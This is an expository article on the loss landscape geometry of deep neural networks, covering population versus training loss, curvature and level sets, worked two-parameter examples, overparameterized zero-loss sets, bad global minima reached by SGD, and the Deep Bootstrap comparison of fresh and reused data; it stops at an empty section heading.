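# Loss landscape geometry of deep neural networks: the population loss, its level sets and its many minima

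## The population loss, the training loss and how a loss surface is described

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training changes these numbers in small steps to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The loss plotted against the parameters forms a surface called the loss landscape. For a network with d parameters, the surface lies over a d-dimensional space, and in large language models d runs into the billions. Most training algorithms compute only the slope at the current parameters and take a step downhill, so the surface's shape affects the route they take and often where they end up.

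A network has two loss surfaces. The training loss is the average loss over the examples in a training set, which an algorithm can compute. The population loss is the average over the whole distribution the data come from, and it measures how well the network will do on examples it was not trained on.

### Two averages of one loss

Write w for the full list of parameters and f(x; w) for the network's output on an input x. An example is a pair (x, y) of an input and its correct label, and the loss on one example, ℓ(w; x, y), compares f(x; w) with y. For numerical targets the usual choice is the squared error, (f(x; w) − y)². Now suppose that examples come from a probability distribution D. The population loss is the expected loss on a fresh example:

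L(w) = E[ℓ(w; x, y)], with (x, y) drawn from D.

The training loss is the average over the n examples in the training set:

L_n(w) = (1/n) · [ℓ(w; x₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(w; xₙ, yₙ)].

Statisticians call the population loss L the risk and the training loss the empirical risk, and *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) uses these names. Nobody can compute L exactly for photographs or English text, because the data distribution D is unknown.

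Berner, Grohs and colleagues (2021), in *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning*, link the two losses with the standard assumption that the training examples and the unseen ones are independent draws from the same distribution D. Under this assumption, L_n(w) is an unbiased estimate of L(w). It may be too high or too low for a particular training set, but its average over all the training sets that could be drawn from D is exactly L(w). Petersen and Zech concede in a footnote that independence is often doubtful in practice.

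That holds for any w fixed before anyone draws the data. It fails for a w chosen by fitting the data, and a very small case shows why. Take a model with one parameter whose output is w whatever the input, and let the labels be +1 or −1 with equal chance. Then L(w) = w² + 1, which is lowest at w = 0, where it equals 1. Draw two examples and fit w to them:

- Half the time the two labels agree. The best fit is then w = 1 or w = −1, with a training loss of 0 and a population loss of 2.
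- Otherwise the labels differ, the best fit is w = 0, and both losses are 1.

On average, the fitted model has a training loss of 1/2 and a population loss of 3/2. If w is instead held fixed at 1, the training loss averages 2, which equals the population loss there. It is 0 for a quarter of the samples, 4 for another quarter and 2 for the rest. The fitted model has w = 1 only for the quarter of samples where the training loss at w = 1 is 0.

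The direction of the error is general. Let w* be the lowest point of L and ŵ the lowest point of L_n. Then

E[L_n(ŵ)] ≤ E[L_n(w*)] = L(w*) ≤ E[L(ŵ)].

The first step holds because ŵ minimizes L_n, the equality because w* does not depend on the sample, and the last step because w* minimizes L. The training loss at its own minimum is therefore, on average, an optimistic estimate of the population loss. Practitioners keep a separate test set for this reason. The parameters are fitted without the test examples, so the average loss on those examples is an unbiased estimate of L. Theorists who want a guarantee without a test set usually bound the largest gap between L and L_n over all the functions the network can represent, since fitting might select any of them. Berner and colleagues point out that this worst-case gap can be a coarse estimate of the gap at the chosen function.

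Writers do not always mean the same surface by "loss landscape". Petersen and Zech define it as the graph of the training loss, and the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) also frames its central question around the critical points of the empirical risk. But *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) studies the population loss, for a two-layer network that learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" network on random Gaussian inputs. A theorem about one surface does not automatically hold for the other.

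### Slopes, curvature and level sets

The same terms describe the surfaces of the population loss and the training loss. The gradient at w is the vector of first derivatives. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent steps the opposite way. A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero. It may be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle, which has lower points on some sides and higher points on others. A local minimum is the lowest point in its neighbourhood, and a global minimum is the lowest point on the whole surface.

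The Hessian, the d × d matrix of second derivatives, gives the curvature of the loss surface. Each of its eigenvectors is a direction in parameter space, and the matching eigenvalue is the curvature along that direction, positive where the surface curves up and negative where it curves down. At a critical point, a step of length s along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h changes the loss by about ½hs². A saddle with at least one negative eigenvalue is called a strict saddle. A critical point with a zero eigenvalue is called degenerate, and the change in loss along the matching eigenvector depends on higher derivatives.

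Level sets describe the surface on a larger scale. A level set is all points with a given loss, like a contour line on a map, and a sublevel set is all points at or below that loss. If a sublevel set has separate pieces, every path from one piece to another must climb above that loss. The height of that climb above the starting level is a barrier. Petersen and Zech call a connected piece of a sublevel set a spurious valley if the piece contains no global minimum.

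Pictures of real loss landscapes need some caution because each shows only two parameter directions, a flat slice through a space of d dimensions. Petersen and Zech warn that a slice along two random directions will very likely be orthogonal to the path that training takes and so miss the most relevant features. They instead plot slices through the end points of three training runs. In those plots, a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units has the widest minima, and the minima become steeper and more disconnected as the networks get deeper and narrower, down to seven hidden layers of 10 units. The plots give a useful impression, but each shows only the single plane through its three end points.

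### A network with two parameters

With only two parameters the whole surface fits on the page. Take the network f(x) = abx, which multiplies its input by b and then by a. Let the correct label be cx for some constant c, and let the inputs have mean 0 and variance 1. The error on one example is (ab − c)x, so the population loss is

L(a, b) = (ab − c)² · E[x²] = (ab − c)².

The function is linear in x, but the surface is curved because the parameters multiply each other, as the weights of successive layers do in any deep network. The target is also realizable, meaning that some parameters reproduce it exactly, in this case any a and b whose product is c. The same formula can be a training loss. *On regularization of gradient descent, layer imbalance and flat minima* (2020) obtains (w₁w₂ − 1)² for a two-layer network of this kind by normalizing the training set.

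The gradient is 2(ab − c) · (b, a). The Hessian is the sum of two parts:

- 2 times the matrix with rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). This part never has a negative eigenvalue.
- 2(ab − c) times the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). This part is proportional to the error and vanishes wherever the fit is exact.

*Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (2022) gives the corresponding split for any smooth loss that depends only on the product of two parameters. Petersen and Zech prove a version of this split for the squared training loss of a shallow network.

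When c = 1, the loss is zero exactly where ab = 1, a hyperbola with one branch where both parameters are positive and one where both are negative. *On the loss landscape of the linear neural network* (Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra, 2026) opens with this surface, but puts a factor of ½ in front of the loss, which halves every curvature. At (1, 1), only the first part of the Hessian is nonzero. Its eigenvalues are 4, in the direction (1, 1) perpendicular to the hyperbola, and 0, in the direction (1, −1) tangent to it. Moving from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) raises the loss to 0.0441, while moving the same distance to (1.1, 0.9) raises it only to 0.0001. That small rise occurs because the hyperbola curves away from the straight step.

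A valley is a connected region of low loss that is long in some directions and steep in others. Lejay and colleagues use the geographers' term thalweg for the line joining the lowest points of a valley floor. In the two-parameter example with c = 1, the floor is level, but the steepness of the walls varies along it. A valley floor can also slope. In Lejay and colleagues' experiments with linear networks, gradient descent quickly reached the thalweg, and the loss kept falling along it towards the global minimum.

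The only other critical point for c = 1 is the origin, where the loss is 1. The first part of the Hessian is zero there, and the second has eigenvalues 2 and −2, so the origin is a strict saddle. Along the line a = b, the loss decreases in both directions from the origin towards the two branches of the hyperbola, while along a = −b it increases. The decrease is slow at first, and the loss is still 0.98 at (0.1, 0.1). *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey that plots the same kind of surface, marks a plateau around the origin.

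The loss is below 1 only when ab lies strictly between 0 and 2, so the sublevel set for any such loss consists of two separate strips, one around each branch. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lie on different branches but give the same function, f(x) = x. Any path between them has to cross a = 0 or b = 0, where the loss is exactly 1. The barrier between the branches is therefore 1, and the straight path through the saddle is among those with the lowest maximum loss. Both strips contain global minima, so neither is a spurious valley.

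When c = 0, the correct output is always zero and the loss becomes a²b². Its minima are the two lines a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin. At a minimum away from the crossing, such as (1, 0), the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0, and the surface is a valley much like the earlier one. At the crossing, both parts of the Hessian vanish, so the matrix is zero. The origin, previously a saddle, is now a minimum, but its second derivatives alone are not enough to show this.

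The crossing is singular as well as degenerate, and the two words need keeping apart. All the minima on the hyperbola are degenerate, since each has a zero eigenvalue. But the hyperbola is a smooth curve, and the loss grows with the square of the distance from it, so a quadratic formula describes the surroundings well once the direction along the curve is set aside. A minimum is singular when that repair fails, either because the set of minima nearby is not smooth or because the loss grows more slowly than the square of the distance. Both happen at the crossing. The point (1, 0.1) lies 0.1 away from the nearest minimum and has a loss of 0.01. The point (0.1, 0.1) also lies 0.1 away from the nearest minimum, and its loss is 0.0001. Low loss therefore takes up unusually much room around a crossing, which matters for any account that ranks minima by the volume around them. (Usage varies, and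 some authors call every degenerate minimum singular.)

### The claim for the population loss

Deep learning theorists often treat the population loss L as the surface that matters, because it measures performance on new data from the same source and the training loss is a noisy estimate of it. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) use this reasoning in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* to justify proving theorems about L. They grant that L is "a theoretical quantity", which no one can evaluate in practice. But the loss and gradient on a single random example are unbiased estimates of L and its gradient, so training on such examples behaves like gradient descent on L with added noise.

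The first half of the view is close to true by definition if ℓ measures what people want, but often it does so only indirectly. In classification, the natural measure is the share of wrong answers, which is not differentiable, so networks usually train on a smoother surrogate such as the logistic loss, as Berner and colleagues describe. The second half is a claim about sampling, and it is weaker than it sounds because the noise averages out at a fixed w, but fitting changes w. The abx surface raises another difficulty, unrelated to sampling. L is zero along an entire curve, so L alone cannot explain why training stops at one point on the curve rather than another.

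The population loss is defined over D, the distribution that produced the training data, but people may use the network on data from a different distribution. Petersen and Zech give the example of a model that predicts the quality of coffee from its price, roast and origin. The buyers in the example avoid coffee that costs less than €1, so their data contain none and the model cannot learn about it. Their population loss can still be low, because they will keep avoiding cheap coffee and will rarely need a prediction for it. However, that low loss does not indicate how well the model will predict for someone who buys only cheap coffee. If the data in use follow a distribution Q, they have their own loss surface, L_Q(w), which is the expected loss on an example drawn from Q.

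Some changes of distribution are harmless. If the inputs to the abx network double in size, the loss becomes 4(ab − c)², which is steeper but has the same minima. Other changes give different losses to settings that had equal loss under the training distribution. Consider a model u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ whose correct output is x₁, and suppose that in the training distribution the two inputs always coincide, with mean 0 and variance 1. The population loss L is then (u₁ + u₂ − 1)², which is zero along a line that includes (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the two inputs become independent in deployment and keep their mean and variance, the loss is (u₁ − 1)² + u₂², which is still 0 at (1, 0) but 2 at (0, 1). More training data would not distinguish the two settings, because L is equal at both. Gradient descent with small steps from (0, 0) raises the two weights equally and stops at (½, ½), where the deployment loss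 is ½.

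## How a finite sample changes the surface

At any fixed w, the training loss L_n(w) approaches the population loss L(w) as n grows, but two surfaces can be close in height and still differ in shape. For example, if L(w) = w² for a single parameter w and the training loss is w² + 0.01 sin(1000w), they never differ by more than 0.01. But the sine term has a slope of up to 10, so the training loss has about 1,600 local minima between w = −5 and w = 5, and gradient descent with small enough steps could stop in any of them. A theorem showing that L_n has the same shape as L therefore has to bound the differences in slope and curvature as well as height.

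### When the critical points match

Mei, Bai and Montanari (2017), in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*, proved a theorem of this kind. They restrict the parameters to a ball of radius r. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every w in the ball satisfies

‖∇L_n(w) − ∇L(w)‖ ≤ τ · √(C d log n / n),

where ∇ stands for the gradient and τ measures how much the gradient varies from one example to the next. The Hessians satisfy the same bound with τ² in place of τ. The factor C grows only logarithmically with r, τ and 1/δ, and n must be at least C d log d.

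The factor √(d/n) in the rate comes from the gradient's d components. Each is an average over n examples with an error of about 1/√n, so the error vector has a length of about √(d/n). The logarithm appears because the bound must hold at every w in the ball at once. A fitted w also lies in the ball, so the bound covers it even though that w depends on the data.

The bound also assumes that extreme examples are rare. The gradient on a single example must have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and the Hessian must meet a slightly weaker condition. The Hessian must also vary smoothly with w. This excludes networks with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative inputs with zero and so puts kinks in the loss surface.

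A second theorem uses the closeness of the slopes to match the critical points of L_n with those of L. It requires L to be "strongly Morse", meaning that wherever the gradient of L has norm at most some ε, every Hessian eigenvalue is at least η in absolute value. This rules out degenerate and nearly degenerate critical points. If n is also at least of order d log n · max(τ²/ε², τ⁴/η²), the critical points of L_n and L correspond one to one. Paired points have the same number of negative Hessian eigenvalues, so minima match minima and saddles match saddles. Once n is somewhat larger, paired points also lie within (2τ/η) · √(C d log n / n) of each other.

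Where L slopes by more than ε, sampling changes the slope by at most ε/2, so L_n has no critical point there. Where L is nearly level, sampling moves each Hessian eigenvalue by at most η/2, so none of them changes sign. Near a minimum with curvature η, the slope of L grows as η times the distance, so an error e in the slope moves the minimum by about e/η. With too few examples, the errors exceed ε/2 and η/2, and the first two conclusions no longer follow. If η = 0, the shift e/η has no limit, however many examples there are.

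Some non-convex problems meet all the conditions. For a single neuron trained to classify with the squared loss, Mei and colleagues show that L_n has exactly one local minimum once n exceeds a constant times d log d, and that gradient descent converges to it exponentially fast. For data from two equally common Gaussian clusters, L_n has two global minima, which are the same two cluster centres in opposite order.

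Tsironis and Moustakas (2025), in *Landscape Complexity for the Empirical Risk of Generalized Linear Models*, studied the case where n is only proportional to d, without the logarithm. For a single neuron with correlated Gaussian inputs and a fixed ratio n/d above 1, they calculated that the average number of critical points typically grows exponentially with d. A few unusual samples can dominate such an average, so a large value does not prove that a typical training set gives a rugged surface. But a very small value means that nearly every sample has no critical point of the kind counted. Asgari, Montanari and Saeed (2025), in *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension*, use this second fact to find where local minima can lie, by bounding their expected number for models that include two-layer networks. Their bound is tight for convex losses.

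### Why deep networks fail the conditions

Many image classifiers are trained on far too few examples for the theorem to apply. CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a small version of the Inception network, with 1,649,402 parameters, on this dataset. Here d/n is about 33, so √(d/n) is about 5.7 before including the logarithm and the constants. A bound that large does not rule out critical points of L_n where L has none. Mei and colleagues also treat cases where d is larger than n, but there they assume that the true parameter vector has only a few nonzero entries and add a penalty that favours such vectors.

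More data would not make the loss satisfy the non-degeneracy condition. Even the abx network with c = 1 violates it, because the Hessian at every minimum has a zero eigenvalue in the direction tangent to the hyperbola. Deep networks have many such directions.

*The Landscape of Non-convex Empirical Risk with Degenerate Population Risk* (Li, Tang and Wakin, 2019) relaxes the condition, requiring only that the lowest eigenvalue be at least η away from zero wherever the gradient is small. A saddle may then have flat directions if the surface also curves clearly downwards in at least one direction, but minima must still curve upwards in every direction. The paper applies this to phase retrieval, the task of recovering a vector from the squared sizes of its projections. In three or more dimensions, the population loss has a continuous family of degenerate saddles, but its two global minima are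 non-degenerate. With enough measurements, the training loss has two matching minima.

Continuous families of minima violate even the relaxed condition. This happens in matrix sensing, where the loss depends on a matrix U only through the product UUᵀ. Rotating the columns of U leaves the product unchanged, so with two or more columns, the Hessian has zero eigenvalues at every minimum. Li and colleagues solve this problem by treating all matrices with the same product as a single point. In the resulting smaller space, the minima are isolated and the condition holds.

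The same repair works for the abx network with c = 1. Replacing the pair (a, b) with its product p = ab turns the loss into (p − 1)², which has one minimum with curvature 2. Noise in the sample moves that minimum slightly, so the minima in (a, b) shift from the hyperbola ab = 1 to a nearby hyperbola.

But in this repair, Li and colleagues admit only matrices U of full rank, because otherwise the sets of equivalent matrices would differ in dimension. In the abx network, the points equivalent to (a, b) have the form (ta, b/t) and trace a curve, except that the origin is equivalent only to itself. This exception does no harm when c = 1, because the origin is not a minimum, but the origin is a minimum when c = 0.

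### What noise does to a crossing

Let the inputs be +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let the labels be pure noise, independent of the inputs, with mean 0 and variance σ². The best prediction is always zero, so c = 0 and the population loss is

L(a, b) = a²b² + σ².

Its minima are again the two crossing lines a = 0 and b = 0. For a training set of n examples, expanding the squares gives

L_n(a, b) = (ab − ĉ)² + constant, where ĉ = (x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ)/n.

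The fitted value ĉ is an average of n independent terms, each with mean 0 and variance σ², so its typical size is σ/√n. For σ = 1 and n = 100, that is 0.1.

Suppose ĉ = 0.1. The minima of L_n then form the hyperbola ab = 0.1, which has one branch where a and b are both positive and one where both are negative. The Hessian of L_n at the origin has eigenvalues 0.2 and −0.2, so the origin, which was a degenerate minimum of L, is a strict saddle of L_n. The minima of L form one connected set, but any path between the two branches of the hyperbola has to cross a barrier of 0.01. If ĉ were −0.1, the branches would lie in the other two quadrants, so the noise determines which arms of the cross join up.

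The gradients still agree as closely as we would expect from the first theorem of Mei and colleagues. The gradient of L_n minus the gradient of L is −2ĉ · (b, a), whose length is at most 0.2 within a distance of 1 from the origin. Although the gradients are nearly equal, the critical points of L_n and L do not match.

The minima also move by different amounts. The point (1, 0), a minimum of L away from the crossing, is about 0.1 from the nearest minimum of L_n. The origin, where the crossing is, is 0.45 from the nearest minima of L_n, at (0.32, 0.32) and (−0.32, −0.32). With 10,000 examples and a typical ĉ of 0.01, these distances fall to 0.01 and 0.14. A hundred times as much data therefore reduces the shift tenfold at (1, 0) but only about threefold at the crossing, where the distance shrinks as n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2).

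Despite this reshaping, every point on the hyperbola ab = 0.1 has a population loss of σ² + 0.01, only 0.01 above the minimum. The points with a loss at most 0.04 above each function's minimum are those with ab between −0.2 and 0.2 for L, and between −0.1 and 0.3 for L_n. Both regions are connected and contain the origin. The region for L_n splits in two only when the permitted excess falls below 0.01, so an observer who could not resolve such small differences in loss would miss the split.

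### Networks that can fit every example

The noise in the abx example could only shift the minima, because two parameters cannot fit 100 noisy labels. A network with more parameters than examples can often fit all of them. With the squared loss and one output per example, a training loss of zero means that w solves n equations,

f(xᵢ; w) = yᵢ for i = 1, …, n,

in d unknowns. Each equation usually removes one dimension from the set of solutions. Cooper (2018), in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, turned this count into a theorem: the set of parameters with zero training loss is generically a smooth surface of dimension d − n.

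With d = 10,000 parameters and n = 1,000 examples, the set of parameters that fit the sample exactly has 9,000 dimensions. At a typical point in this set, the Hessian of L_n has 1,000 positive eigenvalues and 9,000 zeros. This is because the error part of the Hessian is zero where the fit is exact, leaving a sum of n terms, one per example, each of which curves the loss in a single direction.

Several assumptions stand behind the count:

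- The network has more parameters than examples, and no two inputs are the same.
- Its outputs vary smoothly with the parameters. ReLU networks fail this test, although smoothed versions of ReLU pass it.
- "Generically" allows an arbitrarily small change to the labels.
- Each example has one output. With k outputs there are kn equations, and the dimension is d − kn. Ten outputs would reduce the 9,000 dimensions above to zero.

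The theorem also allows the set to be empty. Cooper proves that it is not empty for feedforward networks whose last hidden layer has at least n units and whose activation is smooth, zero for negative inputs and increasing for positive ones. A network with eight inputs, 1,000 hidden units and no bias on its output has 10,000 parameters and meets the width requirement for 1,000 examples.

When the labels are noise-free and the target is realizable, the zero-loss set can be larger than the generic dimension count suggests. For the abx network, one example gives a hyperbola of dimension 2 − 1 = 1, as the count predicts. Each further example with a noise-free label cx gives the same equation, ab = c, so the zero-loss set stays the same however many are added. If one of several labels changes slightly, the equations contradict each other and have no solution.

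In that special case, every population minimum has zero training loss, because a network that reproduces the target makes no error on any example. But when examples are few, zero training loss does not guarantee a population minimum. For example, suppose the earlier linear model u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ with target x₁ now has independent inputs in training too, so that L = (u₁ − 1)² + u₂². If the only training example has both inputs equal to 1 and label 1, the training loss is zero along the whole line u₁ + u₂ = 1. The line contains the population minimum (1, 0), but also (0, 1), where the population loss is 2, and (11, −10), where it is 200.

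Luo, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks*, follow this relation as n grows. In their main example, a network with two neurons and six parameters,

f(x) = a₁ exp(w₁·x) + a₂ exp(w₂·x),

learns a target that consists of one such neuron, with output weight ā and input weights w̄. The inputs x and the weights w₁ and w₂ have two components each. The population minima form three pieces. One is a line on which both neurons have input weights w̄ and their output weights add up to ā. Another is a plane on which the first neuron copies the target and the second has output weight 0 and arbitrary input weights. The third is the same plane with the neurons exchanged.

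With one example, the set of zero-loss points has five dimensions and contains the line and the planes as lower-dimensional subsets. Each further example typically lowers the dimension of the set of imperfect solutions, those that fit the data but not the target, by one. At n = 4, the planes become separated, meaning that each has a neighbourhood containing no imperfect solutions. The line becomes separated at n = 5, and from n = 6 Luo and colleagues expect no imperfect solutions in general. *Disentangle Sample Size and Initialization Effect on Perfect Generalization for Single-Neuron Target* (2024) lists the same separation thresholds of 4 and 5 for a single-neuron target and adds a lower threshold of 3, the smallest number of examples from which a network can recover the target.

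With only four examples for six parameters, the network can still fit the data in many ways that don't match the target. Luo and colleagues prove that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become very small, still ends at the exact target if it starts close enough to one of the planes. They assume noiseless labels and do not show that training from an ordinary random start comes close to a plane.

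### Good and bad solutions on real images

In 2016, Zhang and colleagues tested how well practical networks can fit arbitrary data by training standard image classifiers on random labels, using SGD with the usual settings. The small Inception network reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR10 with random labels, and its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. With the true labels and no regularization, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 85.75%. A larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels on ImageNet, which has more than a million training images in 1,000 categories.

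The experiment shows why bounds on the largest gap between L and L_n are so uninformative for such networks. If a network can fit any labels, the largest gap over all parameter settings is about as big as it can be, regardless of the gap at the setting that training selects. Zhang and colleagues also constructed a two-layer ReLU network that can fit any labels on n distinct inputs with 2n + d parameters, where d is the input dimension. For 50,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, this is 103,072 parameters, about a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network.

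Random labels define a different training loss, however, so these runs are not direct evidence of bad minima on the surface for the true labels. Zhang and colleagues came closer to such evidence when they randomized only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every example, and the test error rose with the share of random labels. If the correctly labelled examples are treated as a smaller training set, a network that also fitted the random labels has perfect training accuracy on this set, but a much higher population loss than a network trained on true labels throughout.

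Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, made SGD end at such solutions. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out a random share of the pixels in each copy and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network until it fitted these copies, then continued training from those weights on the original images with the true labels. They compared this network with one trained on the true labels from an ordinary random start. They ran four architectures on four datasets, each with five random seeds. The test accuracies below are for ResNet18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR10. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case.

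| Method of training on the true labels | Test accuracy from a random start (%) | Test accuracy after random labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| With a penalty on the size of the weights | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| With random crops and flips of the images | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| With momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| With all three | 95.3 | 95.3 |

The two networks in the first row fit the training labels equally well, but one makes nearly three times as many errors on new images. Plain SGD found one or the other depending on its starting point.

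Liu and colleagues credit explicit regularization for the recovery in the lower rows, and argue that it changes the surface far from the minima so that SGD can leave a bad region. Two of the three additions do change the surface, since the penalty adds a term to L_n and the crops and flips enlarge the training set. But momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, does not change L_n, and momentum alone narrowed the gap to 0.2 percentage points, about the size of the variation between runs. At the strength Liu and colleagues used, momentum also makes steady movement about ten times faster, and they note that unusually large steps might let plain SGD escape a bad start. The table therefore supports the weaker conclusion that ordinary improvements to the training recipe are enough to escape, whether or not they change the surface.

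Their measurements of distance need a similar correction, because they are relative to the final length of the weights. After the random-label stage, plain SGD moved the weights by 0.21 times their final length and the full recipe moved them by 12.4 times, a ratio of about sixty. A movement of 12.4 final lengths is possible only if the starting weights were at least 11.4 times as long as the final ones, so most of that figure reflects the shrinking of the weights. Relative to the starting length, plain SGD moved the weights by about 0.2 and the full recipe by about 1, so plain SGD stayed closer to its bad start by a factor of about five.

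### More examples than parameters

Cooper's count applies to exact numerical fits. A classifier only has to produce the right sign or give the right class the highest score. These conditions are inequalities, which remove part of the parameter space without lowering its dimension. A classifier can correctly classify more random examples than it has parameters.

In *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network*, Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues (2025) studied this case using random inputs and labels. Their network had 1,000 trained weights and 50 hidden units, each connected to its own 20 inputs. Gradient descent found weights that classified every example correctly up to about 1.8 examples per weight, although according to earlier calculations such weights exist up to about 2.65. Just below 1.8, the region of low loss had sharp spikes, and gradient descent ended inside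 them. With far fewer examples than weights, the region was broad, flat and easy to explore. The number of examples thus greatly changed the shape of the solution set, while its dimension stayed at 1,000. Because the labels were random, these results describe only the training loss, not generalization.

Language models fall outside Cooper's theorem for other reasons. They usually train on many more tokens (words and word fragments) than they have parameters. If each token gives at least one equation, the equations outnumber the unknowns, and generically no w solves them all. Zambon and colleagues also remark that developers typically do not train large language models to the optimum on their data, so the weights in use may not be near a minimum of L_n.

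The labels in language modelling are random too, in the sense that a text does not determine its next word. If the same passage occurs twice with different continuations, no network can predict both with certainty, and Cooper's result does not cover this case because it requires distinct inputs. Exact repetition is rare for long passages, so a large enough network could still memorize a finite text almost perfectly. But it would then be far from the minimum of L. Suppose a passage has two equally likely continuations and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual one. The best prediction gives each continuation a probability of ½ and has a population loss of 0.69. A network that has memorized one continuation and gives it a probability of 0.99 has a training loss of 0.01 on that example and a population loss of 2.3. So with random labels, d − n can only be the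 dimension of a set of memorizing solutions, and that set does not contain the population minima.

A large n does not make the minima isolated either. Many critical points of larger networks come from the architecture, so they persist for every sample, as the curve of minima in the abx network does. Even with n far above d log d, they prevent the one-to-one match of Mei and colleagues unless equivalent parameter settings count as a single point.

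## Which of the two surfaces training follows

At each step, SGD computes the gradient on a small batch of examples, without evaluating L or L_n in full, and moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction. On average, these steps follow the slope of L if the examples are new to the network and the slope of L_n if they are reused from the training set.

### Fresh examples and reused ones

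Let w_t be the parameters after t steps, α the step size and g_t the average gradient over a batch of m examples. One step of SGD is

w_{t+1} = w_t − α g_t.

Suppose first that every batch is a fresh draw from D, so that no example occurs twice. The parameters w_t depend only on earlier batches, which makes the new batch independent of them. With w_t held fixed, the average of g_t over all possible batches is then ∇L(w_t). Write ξ_t for the difference g_t − ∇L(w_t), and the step becomes

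w_{t+1} = w_t − α∇L(w_t) − αξ_t.

The noise ξ_t has mean zero given w_t, and its covariance shrinks as 1/m. Furman and colleagues set out this decomposition and note that it is exact. They need further assumptions, such as Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions, only to replace SGD with a continuous random process. The drift in one-pass training therefore comes from L.

Now let the batches come from a fixed training set of n examples, each equally likely. Given that set, the average of g_t is ∇L_n(w_t), so the step is

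w_{t+1} = w_t − α∇L_n(w_t) − αζ_t,

where ζ_t again has mean zero. Compared with the one-pass case, the drift contains an extra term, ∇L_n − ∇L. The noise ξ_t is new at every step and partly cancels over many steps. The extra term comes from the sample and is the same whenever the run passes through the same w. After the first visit, w_t also depends on the examples in the batch, so the unbiasedness that holds for a w fixed in advance no longer applies.

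Training on a shuffled, finite dataset is one-pass training during the first epoch (one complete pass over the data), because each batch contains examples not yet used to update the parameters. From the second epoch on, the examples are reused.

Training can follow the gradient of L on average at every step and still end at the minimum of L_n. This happens in the one-parameter model from the first section, whose output is w and whose labels are +1 or −1 with equal chance. The gradient on an example with label y is 2(w − y), which is the population gradient 2w plus the noise −2y. In one pass over n examples, with a step size of 1/(2t) at step t, each step sets w to the average of the labels so far. The pass therefore ends exactly at the average of all n labels, which is the minimum of L_n, and the average excess population loss there is 1/n. Splitting the gradient into population gradient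 and noise thus describes the average step, but doesn't determine how much the end point depends on the sample.

### A direct comparison on images

In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) measured how much reusing examples affects image classifiers. They trained each network twice with the same code, once on reused examples (the "Real World") and once on fresh ones (the "Ideal World"). The first run's test error equals the second's plus a gap, which they call the bootstrap error. If the gap is small, explaining why a network generalizes reduces to explaining why it learns quickly from fresh data.

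CIFAR10 has far too few images for the fresh run, so Nakkiran and colleagues built a substitute. A generative model produced six million similar images, and a classifier with 98.5% accuracy labelled them. The Real World network trained on 50,000 of these images for 100 epochs, and the Ideal World network trained on 5 million in a single pass. Both runs processed 5 million examples, with the same batch size and step-size schedule. They were both stopped early if the Real World training error fell below 1%.

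The comparison used soft-error, which is one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label. For a convolutional network, a vision transformer and a fully connected network, the two runs' soft-errors on test images stayed close throughout training, even though the Real World run had a large gap between training and test error. Across 500 random convolutional architectures with between 70,000 and 5.5 million parameters, the final soft-errors were often within 3% of each other.

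In one of their comparisons, a fully connected network with 1.17 billion parameters could represent every function that a convolutional network with 6.6 million parameters could. Both reached almost zero training error on the 50,000 images, but the convolutional network did much better on new images. It had the same advantage in the Ideal World, where there was no training set to fit. Its faster descent on L therefore seems enough to explain the advantage, without the usual explanation that SGD steers it to a better minimum of L_n.

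A second experiment, on photographs of dogs and birds, was a weaker test. Only 155,000 images were available, so even the "fresh" run made almost eight passes over them, with random crops and flips.

Nakkiran and colleagues list several cases where the gap is not small:

- It grew when the training set was small or when they left out random crops and flips.
- It was large for plain linear regression with 1,000 parameters and 20 examples.
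- It can be large when the test error goes up and down again during training.
- The test loss, as opposed to the soft-error, differed drastically between the two worlds.

The last exception matters most here, because the test loss is the estimate of L. Once a network has fitted its training labels, further training makes its weights grow and pushes its predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1. A confident mistake then has a very high loss, although its soft-error is at most 1.

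Two networks can have the same soft-error but different error rates and population losses. Suppose that images of some kind have label A 90% of the time and label B otherwise, for no visible reason. A network trained on fresh data learns to give A a probability of 0.9. A network that has fitted every noisy label tends, according to Nakkiran and colleagues, to behave like a random sampler, here predicting A with near certainty on 90% of new images and B on the rest. Both networks have a soft-error of 0.18. When each predicts its most probable label, the first is wrong 10% of the time and the second 18%. The population loss of the first is 0.33, while that of the second grows without limit as its confidence approaches certainty.

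The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than the one about surfaces, namely that reusing examples raises a typical image classifier's soft-error only slightly until it has fitted its training set. Similar soft-error at each step does not show that the two runs took similar routes through parameter space. The match also cannot be a general property of L_n, since SGD from a bad start can end at the bad global minima described in the previous section.

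### How a second pass can undo the first

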